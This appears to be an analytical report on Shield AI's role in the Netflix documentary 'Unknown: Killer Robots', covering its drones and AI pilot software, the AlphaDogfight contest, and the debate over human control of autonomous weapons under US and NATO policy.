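# Shield AI in Netflix's Unknown: Killer Robots and other media

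## The film, the company and the terms of the dispute

*Unknown: Killer Robots* is a 68-minute documentary about artificial intelligence in war, directed by Jesse Sweet. Netflix released it on 10 July 2023 as one of four films in its *Unknown* series, which came out weekly that month. The other three are about a pyramid, a burial cave and a space telescope. TView's entry for *Unknown* lists Story Syndicate as the production company and Dan Cogan and Liz Garbus among the executive producers. Netflix advertised the film as featuring both the people "racing to build these technologies" and the activists who want to expose their dangers.

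One of the builders featured in Unknown: Killer Robots is Shield AI, a San Diego defence company whose software flies drones and jets without a remote pilot. Its founders had talked to magazines before the film and have given many interviews since, but a Netflix film reaches people who never read the defence press. The film presents the debate over whether software should ever decide to attack a person. That debate is hard to follow, partly because people use the same few words, especially "autonomous", for very different machines.

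### Who appears, and for whom they speak

AllMovie's entry for *Unknown* lists 24 people by role. Four work for Shield AI, more than for any other organisation, including Brandon Tseng, a co-founder and former Navy SEAL, and Nathan Michael, the chief technology officer. Two work for Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and one each for Ghost Robotics, which makes four-legged robots, and Israel Aerospace Industries. In total, eight of the 24 come from companies that sell to armed forces, and a US Air Force lieutenant colonel also appears. A headcount is only a rough guide to a film's balance because it leaves out how long each person talks.

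The best-known critic is Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. Max Tegmark appears as a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so he and Javorsky are not really independent voices. Izumi Nakamitsu is the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. A speaker from Afghans for a Better Tomorrow also appears. It is an advocacy group with roots in Afghanistan, where Tseng served.

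Three commentators are in the film neither to sell a product nor to campaign for a ban, so they are harder to place on either side. CNAS's *Unknown* (2023), a notice from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, names them as Paul Scharre, Stacie Pettyjohn and Robert Work. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, wrote *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons. Pettyjohn is a defence analyst at the centre. Work was US deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017 and pressed the Pentagon to adopt AI in that role.

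Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to look for new medicines. They are in the film because they found that the same method could design poisons. Their work illustrates the problem of dual use, where a technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. The other speakers include better-known figures such as the politician Andrew Yang and the journalist Nick Bilton, whom 4KFilmDB's entry for *Unknown* lists as stars alongside Tegmark.

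### The company

Brandon Tseng founded Shield AI in 2015 with his older brother Ryan and an engineer, Andrew Reiter. Brandon had just left the Navy after seven years, including two deployments to Afghanistan, and was about to start at Harvard Business School. Ryan had built a wireless-charging company, WiPower, and sold it to the chipmaker Qualcomm. Reiter was working on camera-based navigation for robots at Draper, a research laboratory in Massachusetts. The three met 30 investors in two weeks. Twenty-nine turned them down, and the other wanted a drone that takes selfies. They built their prototype with a little over $100,000 from friends and family. In 2016 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology quickly, gave them a first contract worth $1 million.

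Tseng has explained the founding idea in more than one way. The usual version is that soldiers had died going through doors, and a drone could go in first. He gave S&P Global a much broader version while his brother was still chief executive, saying he had asked himself what the military of 2035 would look like and concluded that "AI should be piloting and commanding every military asset". I don't think the two versions conflict, if that drone was only ever the first step.

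In *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*, Cushman reports that Ryan Tseng described a strategy of "climbing the aviation food chain", from small indoor drones up to larger aircraft.

Shield AI has grown quickly. It had about 150 employees in 2020, and when the film came out, its most recent funding round, in June 2022, had valued it at $2.3 billion. Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the valuation had reached $12.7 billion by March 2026. In November 2026 the company, which now often calls itself just "Shield", announced in *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026) that it would buy the radar maker and raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion. That valuation is conditional, because the investors will pay only if the purchase closes, which the company expects in early 2027. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne*,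 the staff had more than doubled in a year to nearly 2,300, and every end user so far was a government.

Fortune (2025) reported that Gary Steele, who came from the software industry, replaced co-founder Ryan Tseng as chief executive in May 2025. Shield AI's *Company Leaders* page lists Brandon Tseng as president and co-founder, and Ryan Tseng as president, co-founder and chief strategy officer. Michael is still chief technology officer. The page does not list Reiter.

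### How Nova searches a building

Nova, the company's first product, is an unarmed quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) about the size of a steering wheel. It is designed for what soldiers call the fatal funnel, the doorway or hallway where anyone entering a building is exposed to fire. Someone inside can aim at the door and wait, while the first soldier through it does not know who is there.

Brandon Tseng demonstrated the Nova drone in June 2020 at a training site near San Diego, in a mock house made of shipping containers with furniture and dummies inside. The user holds Nova on an open palm, presses a button on its side and waits for a green light. The rotors start and the drone lifts off. Someone opens the door, and the drone flies in and continues without anyone steering it.

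Indoors, Nova relies on a camera and on lidar, a sensor that measures distances by reflecting laser light off surfaces. The software has to build a floor plan from these measurements while working out where the drone is on it, a problem roboticists call simultaneous localisation and mapping. This is difficult because an error in the drone's estimated position distorts the map, and a distorted map throws off the next estimate of position. Shield AI has disclosed little about its own solution, but observers can see the drone go from room to room, avoid obstacles and find its way out again.

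Meanwhile the user outside watches a smartphone, which shows live video from the drone on half of the screen and the growing floor plan on the other. The user taps the map to mark any person, weapon or suspicious box he sees, and the rest of the team can check the marked map before going in. In the demonstration Nova covered about 2,000 square feet (186 square metres) a minute. It came out of the front door in just under 60 seconds and landed on Tseng's hand.

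A closed door stops the drone, and an enemy can knock it out of the air. It can still be useful, since an enemy who knocks it down reveals that someone is there. But a container house with dummies is an easy test. Cushman, citing the company, writes that US and allied special operations forces have used Nova in combat since 2018, but the details of those missions are mostly secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how well it performs under fire.

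### What Hivemind adds

A soldier could also fly a small drone into a house by remote control, but concrete walls weaken radio signals and block GPS, and a pilot who can't see the video feed will lose the drone. In Cushman's report, Ryan Tseng compares this to electronic warfare, in which an enemy deliberately jams the same signals. Software that can cope with the inside of a building should go some way towards coping with jamming.

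That software is Hivemind, which Shield AI calls an AI pilot when it flies an aircraft. It is meant to estimate the aircraft's position from onboard sensors, choose the next move based on what they detect, and continue the mission if the radio link drops. An ordinary autopilot follows a preset course and usually needs satellite positioning to do so. Brandon Tseng has compared Nova and Hivemind to a Google phone and Android, the operating system that also runs on other makers' phones. By late 2025, according to Fortune, large defence contractors had begun to try out Hivemind on their own experimental aircraft.

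The methods under the name probably differ considerably between aircraft. Much of the company's work on fighter jets goes back to Heron Systems, a firm it bought after starting the Nova line of drones. Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task repeatedly in simulation and adjusts itself to score higher. In August 2020 Heron's program beat those of seven other companies, and then an experienced F-16 pilot, in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Winning a simulated dogfight and mapping an unfamiliar house have little in common as engineering problems. They matter together because the company offers both skills as a single product, which can fly an unarmed quadcopter or an armed jet.

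### Autonomy and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Human Rights Watch (2025), which campaigns against such weapons, similarly describes software that identifies a target using data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and a weapon that then fires without an operator's approval or review. The weapon must select the target as well as attack it, so a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft does not meet the definition if a pilot chose that aircraft first.

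The tightest form of human control over an armed machine is a human in the loop, where a person must approve each attack. If nobody answers the request for approval, the weapon does not fire.

Under supervision with a veto, the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can work like this against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve every burst. How much control the veto gives the supervisor depends on how long they have to use it.

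A commander can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a kind of target, and let the machine act within them. Soldiers have long worked from a commander's intent in this way, and some people in defence would extend the idea to machines. The Harpy, a drone from Israel Aerospace Industries, comes close to this. It circles over an area, looks for signals from enemy radars and dives into a radar when it finds one. A person decides to launch it without knowing which radar it will hit or who will be nearby.

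Only approval of each attack keeps a weapon outside the definition. A weapon under a veto, or one that works within limits set in advance, still selects and attacks without further action by a person. A manufacturer can therefore say quite truthfully that humans control its weapon, and a campaigner can call the same weapon autonomous with equal justice. (The US government's own term, human judgment, does not settle the matter, since it does not by itself require approval of each attack.)

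The dispute matters in practice because Hivemind's main attraction for a military buyer is that it keeps working when communications fail, and both approval and a veto need communications. However good its software, an armed aircraft that loses its link must either hold fire until the link comes back or act on limits that somebody set before take-off.

Nova moves by itself, but it carries no weapons, and the person with the phone decides what counts as a threat. The older Predator drone carried missiles, and a crew on the ground flew it and decided when to fire. Nova is more autonomous than the Predator but far less dangerous. Its map may guide soldiers who are about to shoot, and a mistake on it could get someone killed, but the soldiers still decide whether to fire.

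According to Burt's review *Unknown* (2023), the film nevertheless opens with the drone mapping buildings and then moves to a very brief explanation of autonomous weapons. A drone like Nova can already find its way through unfamiliar buildings. To turn it into an autonomous weapon, engineers would have to add an explosive charge or a gun, install software that recognises targets, and allow it to strike without human approval.

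## The two cases made in the film

Brandon Tseng's argument in *Unknown: Killer Robots* draws on his experience in Afghanistan, where he lost colleagues. Troops there often had to clear buildings, which means searching every room until they know nobody inside can attack them. Tseng wants a drone, instead of a soldier, to go first through the "fatal funnel", the doorway area where anyone entering is most exposed.

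The case is strong partly because viewers have to accept so little to agree with it. A soldier who steps into a dark room has perhaps a second to decide whether the figure in the corner is holding a rifle, and a mistake either way can kill someone. A team that sends in a drone risks only the drone, and has more time to decide because nobody is standing in the doorway.

Viewers then see Tseng and his colleagues testing Nova, Shield AI's indoor drone. Laurie Calhoun, a writer on drone warfare, reports the conversation in the Libertarian Institute's *The Deadliest Premise* (2024). A colleague explains the drone's heat-sensing camera: anything at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit (37 Celsius) is probably a human. The colleague adds, "People are considered threats until deemed otherwise." Tseng then says, "It is about eliminating the fog of war to make better decisions." (The fog of war is soldiers' term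 for how little anyone knows in the middle of a fight.)

A heat-sensing camera can show that three people are in the back room, but not whether they are fighters or a family hiding from the fighting. Somebody still has to work out from the picture who they are, and until then all three count as threats under the colleague's rule.

Tseng also argues that if the United States does not develop military AI, Russia or China will, and American soldiers will then face machines they don't have themselves.

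### The AI fighter pilot

Shield AI's other project in the film is software that flies fighter jets. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, predicts that it will fly the F-16. Rishabh Chauhan, reviewing the film for The Envoy Web, describes a scene in which a pilot loses a duel with an AI aircraft.

None of the film's reviewers names the contest. It is most likely the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, the DARPA tournament that Heron Systems won the year before Shield AI bought it. But the scene could also come from a later session. A Shield AI marketing text on the business directory SourceHere advertises a 99% win rate against active-duty Air Force and Navy pilots in simulated F-16 dogfights, which would require more than the five fights against a human pilot in the trials. The link to Shield AI is fairly clear either way. Video Detective's cast list for the film lists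 Brett Darcey as Shield AI's head of product, and he was Heron's general manager when Shield AI bought the firm.

*AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) reports that on the first day of the tournament, eight teams' programs fought five kinds of simulated opponent, including a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile or a large drone. The next day they fought each other, and four went through to the finals. Heron, which had 30 employees, beat Aurora Flight Sciences and then Lockheed Martin. Its last opponent was a human F-16 pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard, callsign "Banger", who had graduated from the Air Force's elite course for weapons instructors.

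Heron's program won 5–0. According to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, the program won the first four rounds quickly, aiming very precisely as the two aircraft looped past each other. In the fifth, Banger tried to gain some distance with hard turns. He lasted longer, but he didn't land a shot in any of the five rounds.

Heron's program had trained on four billion simulated dogfights, according to *AI Versus Ace*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Center for Public Integrity explains that pilots in training contests normally have to stay 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart and may not attack head-on, but the program flew straight at its opponent, to within about 100 feet. The training rule is meant to prevent collisions, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at that range may fly into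 the wreckage. A program trained only in a simulator has no incentive to avoid this unless its designers penalise it.

The set-up of the contest probably also helped the program. The aircraft had only guns, and DARPA added a simulated missile the following year, according to The War Zone's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In “Digital Dogfights” Headed For L-39*. James Valpiani, an Air Force general who manages DARPA's current work in this area, told Aerospace America that all earlier research on AI in air combat had used "some kind of simulation" in place of what a human pilot experiences. In his newer programme, the software must use the same sensors as other aircraft in the fleet and can know no more than a human pilot would.

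The 5–0 result is good evidence that software can outfly an expert at close range with guns in a simulator, but much weaker evidence about war. JK Sooja, who reviewed the film for Common Sense Media, nevertheless came away believing that AI can "win any dogfight with any human easily".

Michael's forecast looks better than the simulator scene alone would suggest. Fortune (2024) reported that the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments, flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023, two months after the film came out, and had made about two dozen similar flights by the following May. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in it on 2 May 2024. Easley (2024), in *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall*, calls the Shield AI software on that flight "a direct descendant" of Heron's tournament winner. Kendall pressed a button on his control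 stick to start the software in each of ten or a dozen situations, while a safety pilot sat behind him. Darcey told Easley that the software was not really built even to fly from one place to another. It was designed to work out what the enemy aircraft was doing and get its own jet into a position that was both safe and good for shooting.

In 2026 DARPA and the Air Force flew standard F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. These are still test flights with a person in the cockpit, but the AI is flying real aircraft rather than ones in a video game.

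### The critics

Emilia Javorsky makes the broadest objection, which is that Americans have spent 70 years building the most sophisticated military in the world and now have to decide whether to hand control of it to software. This has little to do with Nova, which carries no weapon, but it applies strongly to the AI fighter pilot, because a dogfight moves too fast for anyone to approve each manoeuvre. Even then, a person can keep some control by deciding that a fight should start, as Kendall did with his button, before leaving the flying to the software.

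Izumi Nakamitsu has two objections to autonomous weapons. Calhoun reports her concern that nobody knows whether machines can tell civilians from combatants, a problem that better engineering could solve. High on Films also quotes her calling it "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" for machines to use lethal power against people without human intervention. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine.

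Her doubt about civilians applies much more to some of Shield AI's products than to others. An enemy fighter jet is a military target with no civilians aboard, while a house in a village is about the hardest case. So the air-combat software, though it looks more frightening on screen, is less open to her objection than an armed Nova would be.

Paul Scharre's example is about a machine that applies the law correctly. When he was an Army Ranger in Afghanistan, he was with a small team near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six approached with some goats. She walked slowly around the team, and the soldiers later realised she had been reporting their position to insurgents by radio. The laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, so by scouting for the insurgents she had arguably made herself a lawful target. Nobody on the team even suggested shooting her, but a robot that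 followed the law strictly might have fired. Scharre also tells this story in *Army of None*.

High on Films describes this part of the film as a conflict between what is legal and what is right. Scharre's team didn't need a written rule against shooting children. An engineer could program one into a machine, but would have to think of every such case beforehand. Scharre has, however, picked a day when soldiers behaved well. Frightened or angry soldiers have killed civilians too, and a defender of the machines could fairly reply that software does not panic. The example would matter a great deal for a Hivemind aircraft that attacked people on the ground, but it has no bearing on Nova as an unarmed scout or on a dogfight between jets.

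Max Tegmark discusses dual use more generally, pointing out that fire and human intelligence are both dual use. The film's most alarming example comes from Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, whose drug-discovery software normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. Burt recounts that they reversed this preference for a presentation on misuse and let the program run. Within hours it had produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of them similar to the nerve agent VX. These were only computer designs, and anyone who wanted the weapon would still have to make the chemical.

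The experiment shows how little work it can take to turn a useful program into a harmful one. It is not evidence about Shield AI's products, which have no connection with chemistry, but the lesson also applies to drones. High on Films mentions a simulation in the film of a drone hunting a person down a narrow corridor, the kind of place Nova explores for soldiers. The film illustrates the same point with other companies' robot dogs. One learns to cross bricks and an oily floor so that it can go where people can't, and then similar dogs appear with machine guns mounted on them.

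Robert Work assures viewers in the film that people will still decide whether to kill. He knows how Pentagon officials thought about AI, but he had left office years before the film and can't bind his successors. It is also unclear whether he means that a person will approve each attack or only that a commander will set limits in advance. Javorsky and Nakamitsu would accept approval of each attack much more readily than limits alone.

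### Does saving soldiers justify the machines?

Written out as steps, the argument from soldiers' lives runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers die because they have to enter dangerous places first.
2. A machine can go in before them and find out what they need to know.
3. Better information leads to better decisions about whom to shoot.
4. If a machine may scout in a soldier's place, it may also fight in a soldier's place.
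5. Rivals will build fighting machines whatever the United States does.

The danger to soldiers is real, and even Calhoun, who dislikes nearly everything else about the argument, calls it "entirely natural" for those who have seen war to want less of it for others. A drone can also enter a building before soldiers do, at least if the doors are open. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, reports that Israeli forces used Nova in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza.

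Calhoun disputes the step from information to better decisions. She was struck by how casually the colleague said that people count as threats "until deemed otherwise", and that nobody in the film objected. She considers this a presumption of guilt and connects it to the American drone campaigns after 2001, in which, according to documents leaked by the former intelligence analyst Daniel Hale, the government treated military-age men in certain places as combatants. If the people choosing targets already assume this, better sensors will only help them find more men who fit the assumption. She therefore thinks it matters little whether a person or a program applies the rule.

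This is a good objection, but it probably reads too much into one remark. A soldier about to enter a room has to treat a stranger inside as a possible threat by having a weapon ready and taking cover, but that doesn't give the soldier permission to shoot. Courts presume innocence, and the laws of war have a similar rule. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but never ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Soldiers can follow that rule and still take precautions when they enter a room.

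The remark becomes a problem when someone programs it into a machine. A soldier can be wary of a person without firing, and can change his mind when the person turns out to be harmless. An armed drone that used the same default as its rule for firing would shoot at any unidentified person. So I think Calhoun is wrong that it makes little difference who applies the presumption, but right that somebody in the film should have challenged it.

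Her second objection is to moving robots from scouting to fighting. Soldiers are justified in killing in a close fight partly because they would otherwise die themselves. When a drone attacks a suspect in a country with no friendly troops, nobody on the attacking side is in danger, so that justification disappears. Replacing the remaining soldiers with robots would remove it everywhere, since a robot has no life to defend. Calhoun also doubts that such strikes save soldiers' lives, arguing that Congress would never have agreed to send ground troops to many of the places where the United States used armed drones.

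That seems right about the strikes she has in mind. It doesn't show that every attack without friendly troops nearby is wrong, because armies also attack to protect civilians or to stop an enemy who will threaten their soldiers next week. But anyone defending such an attack has to make one of those arguments, because force protection, the aim of keeping one's own soldiers alive, can't justify an attack when none of them is at risk.

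Rivals of the United States are also interested in AI pilots. The War Zone reported in 2021 that, according to Chinese accounts, Chinese pilots had also regularly lost simulated dogfights to AI. Ryan Tseng cited China's results as a reason to put Heron's software into service. These results give the United States a reason to develop AI pilots and learn how to defeat them. They are a weaker reason for letting software choose targets by itself, unless waiting for human approval would lose the fight. That may be true when jets fight at close range, but it is not obviously true when the target is a man in a house.

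The film includes an older version of the same hope. High on Films notes that Richard Gatling invented his hand-cranked machine gun after seeing how soldiers suffered in the American Civil War. He hoped that one man with the gun could do the work of many, so fewer would have to fight. But armies did not shrink, and once both sides had machine guns, the guns killed far more soldiers than Gatling could have hoped to save. The protection a new weapon gives the first side to have it may be gone ten years later.

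Tseng has a good reply to Calhoun in the case of Nova, which is an unarmed scout. The soldiers outside the door are risking their lives and will go in with or without the drone. If it shows them a family in the back room, they can call out, wait, or go in knowing that there are children behind the wall. Without it, they might throw a grenade first. On this view, protecting soldiers also protects civilians, because a soldier who is less afraid has less reason to shoot early. There are no figures on how often this has happened, but the reasoning is sound as long as the soldiers use the information that way.

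The reply gets weaker further up Shield AI's product line. Mathews reports that the company has discontinued Nova, and Ryan Tseng told her that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was fairly small. Its main aircraft is now the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that helps others aim. In April 2025 one flew some 80 kilometres into Russian-held territory over two days, found two military headquarters and barracks where Russian crews were operating attack drones by remote control, and then helped Ukrainian forces destroy them. Those crews were endangering Ukrainian soldiers, so Calhoun's point about force protection does not apply. But the V-BAT was being used to find people to attack, so the mission cannot be described as a way of sparing those inside.

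Tseng would need a different argument for the X-BAT, an autonomous fighter jet that Shield AI unveiled in October 2025 and plans to start producing in 2029.

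## What Shield AI told other media about weapons and human decisions, 2020 to 2026

Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine who had fought house to house in Fallujah, profiled Shield AI for WIRED in October 2020. The company posted a notice of the article under the title *A Navy SEAL, a Quadcopter, and a Quest to Save Lives* (2020). It was then selling its unarmed indoor drone to special operations forces. Ackerman raised the fear that unarmed drones that navigate on their own would lead to armed drones that make their own decisions. Shield AI told him it had no immediate plans to develop armed drones.

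Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who advised Shield AI, had helped it develop an ethical framework. She told Ackerman that the point was to make the human more effective without taking anyone "out of the loop". She was more worried about what China and Russia might do.

A company that says it has "no immediate plans" commits itself to very little. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems and its dogfighting software, and by 2026 its Hivemind software was flying one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Over that time, the company has hardly changed what it tells journalists about who decides to kill.

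### The interviews of 2024 and 2026

*Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024) is a TechCrunch interview with Brandon Tseng, conducted a few weeks after he had been in Kyiv selling drones. MacColl reports that he firmly opposes fully autonomous weapons. Tseng, who had faced the choice to use lethal force himself as a SEAL, told her that it "will always be a human decision" and that the US military took the same view. When she asked what would happen if the military changed its position, he called this "a crazy hypothetical" because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted it.

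In the same interview, he said one person could command a million drones. He compared this to *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel in which a boy directs fleets, except that robots would replace the people.

In 2026, Tseng repeated the claim about human decisions on the business podcast Masters of Scale. The episode, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, is undated, but it was probably recorded between March and August. The host, Bob Safian, mentions a valuation of almost $13 billion, which Shield AI reached in March, and Tseng gives a lower count of lost Predator drones than he did in August. Tseng now calls the choice to kill "100% a human decision" and says this is the policy of his company, the Pentagon and NATO. He says the machine then helps carry out the commander's intent.

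Other interviews that summer dealt more directly with weapons. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reports Ryan Tseng's claim that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. Shield AI sells Hivemind, and the figure is hard to interpret without the hit rate of the same munitions when they don't use it.

In August, Brandon Tseng (2026) told the website War on the Rocks, in the interview *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, that Hivemind has flown on more than 30 platforms, including Ukrainian one-way attack drones. He said the company took three years to get an AI pilot to fly the F-16 and 120 days to get one to fly the Firejet, a jet drone made by Kratos. Two engineers can now do the job for an attack drone in under two weeks. He told Safian that four years earlier it would have taken 150 engineers 18 months.

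Tseng estimates that about 90% of the work carries over from one vehicle to the next, so lessons from quadcopters improve the V-BAT, and lessons from the V-BAT improve the fighter jets. Ackerman's fear about where the technology would go was therefore roughly right. The software could move to a drone that already had a warhead, so nobody had to put a gun on Nova.

An attack drone that flies itself does not necessarily choose its own target. A soldier can select a vehicle on a screen and let the software steer the last kilometre after jamming cuts the video. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that nobody had yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia had come closest with its V2U. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation was already routine in Ukraine. Hivemind probably has this more limited role on attack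 drones there, but a hit rate alone doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the targets.

### The case for Tseng's position

Tseng's view is close to ordinary military practice. An officer who orders soldiers to hold a bridge decides that they may shoot, tells them at whom and where, and answers for the result, but does not approve every shot. Artillery gets even less supervision, because nobody can call back a shell once it is fired. If a drone attacks only what its commander has described, in the place and period the commander has chosen, a person has decided to use force in much the same sense. The drone may also hit the right target more often than a shell would.

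Jamming strengthens this case. On a front where jamming soon cuts every radio link, the practical alternative to a drone that can finish an attack on its own may be an artillery barrage, which is hardly safer for people living nearby.

Tseng also argues that the software cannot exceed its limits. He says his Tesla drives itself but will never start to fly, because nobody engineered it to. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because serious critics worry that an attack drone will do what its engineers built it to do, but to the wrong person. Few of them worry that it will acquire a new ability. A self-driving car can likewise misread a junction without acquiring one.

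### What US policy requires

Readers can check Tseng's claim about U.S. Department of Defense policy against the published *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that weapons with autonomous functions let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

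Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces start using it. Among other things, they must verify that it will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that otherwise it will break off or request input from an operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, or for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

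The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. It interprets human judgment to mean that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without requiring manual control. The "appropriate" level of judgment can differ from one weapon to another and between functions of the same weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, similarly told reporters when the current version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

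Tseng is roughly right about US policy if he means that a person must decide to use the weapon and answer for it, but wrong if he means that a person must decide on each attack. NATO's principles are just as loose. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes them as calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Pentagon officials sometimes overstate the US rule too. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

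American practice may be stricter than the policy. MacColl writes that the military does not currently buy fully autonomous weapons, although companies are free to develop them. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons.

Tseng's claim that no one wants them was doubtful even when he made it. Five months earlier, Air Force secretary Frank Kendall had flown in the AI-controlled F-16. The Los Angeles Times (2024) carried the Associated Press report, in which the jet exceeded 550 miles an hour (885 km/h) and came within 1,000 feet (300 metres) of an F-16 with a human pilot. After the flight, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the software, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. The version PBS published quotes him as adding, "It's a security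 risk not to have it."

After a flight with Shield AI's own software, Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, had raised the idea of trusting a machine to make such a decision, so Tseng could hardly call it a crazy hypothetical. Kendall may have meant only that the technology was good enough, not that he wanted it to decide without permission. MacColl also mentions Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Shield AI's rival Anduril, who had just implied that fully autonomous weapons were no worse than land mines.

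US policy has since moved further from Tseng's description. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In a memorandum on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

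Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week later. He asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would specify more of what "human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. A Hivemind drone that has lost its radio link might have difficulty meeting those requirements. But Liang also reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in the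 summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### One person and a million drones

Tseng says that a human always makes the decision to kill, and also that one human can command a million drones. A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to do both.

Suppose that 1,000 of the million drones find something to attack at the same moment, and each sends the commander a request for permission. If the commander takes 30 seconds over each request, answering them all will take eight hours and 20 minutes. To finish within five minutes, the commander would have to spend 0.3 seconds on each or bring in 99 colleagues.

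A commander can save some of this time by deciding about groups of targets. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one decision could send 200 drones against 30 tanks. The drones would still count as semi-autonomous weapons, because a person had picked out those tanks. But a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is not a specific target group, so a drone ordered to attack any such tank east of the river before dawn is an autonomous weapon under the directive. A million drones spread over a front would constantly meet targets that nobody knew about when the drones took off, and only general orders like this can cover those targets.

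In practice, then, "a human decides" would have to mean that a human set the limits in advance. Tseng came close to saying this when he told Safian that the systems will not make these decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so", which implies that humans may allow them.

Tseng and the campaigners can therefore both say that a human must decide, though he may mean the decision to send the weapon out, while they mean the decision to attack a particular person or vehicle. The meaning of "in the loop" also varies. Safian introduced Hivemind as software that works without a human in the loop, and Tseng did not object, presumably because he thought Safian meant flying. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control",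 a phrase the American directive does not use as its standard.

The directive's categories are also open to argument. It defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by the intention to use it only on targets an operator has selected. Two drones with the same camera and recognition software could therefore fall into different categories because of how their users plan to operate them.

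Limits set in advance can also be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. Tseng gave Ackerman an example in 2020, although he told it to show why soldiers need better information. A friend of his, a fighter pilot, was flying over an Islamic State training camp in Syria. A surveillance drone had confirmed more than a hundred fighters there, and the pilot's superiors had cleared him to bomb it. Something felt wrong, so he waited, with only minutes of fuel left, and dozens of children began to come out of the compound, which was also a school. He returned to his carrier without dropping his bombs. A drone with the same orders would have attacked, unless it could recognise children and its commander had thought to tell it to look for them.

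Tseng's reason for trusting the US military has a similar problem. He told Safian that for every Hellfire missile his side fired from a Predator, it called off 25 missions because of the risk to civilians or because nobody knew who was inside the building. Analysts studied each mission, and colonels and generals watched the video. If that is how the military avoided killing civilians, it depended on many people looking at one target for a long time. A commander with a million drones could not give any single target that much attention.

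### Would a million drones prevent a war?

When Safian said that millions of drones overhead might sound terrifying, Tseng replied that they would deter war. He expects AI and autonomy to be the most important non-nuclear deterrent of the next hundred years. The United States now warns other countries by parking an aircraft carrier off their coasts, but its rivals have built anti-ship missiles with enough range to threaten the carrier. Large numbers of cheap drones would take over its role. Tseng believes that if Ukraine had put even hundreds of thousands of them on its border a week before the invasion, Putin would not have invaded.

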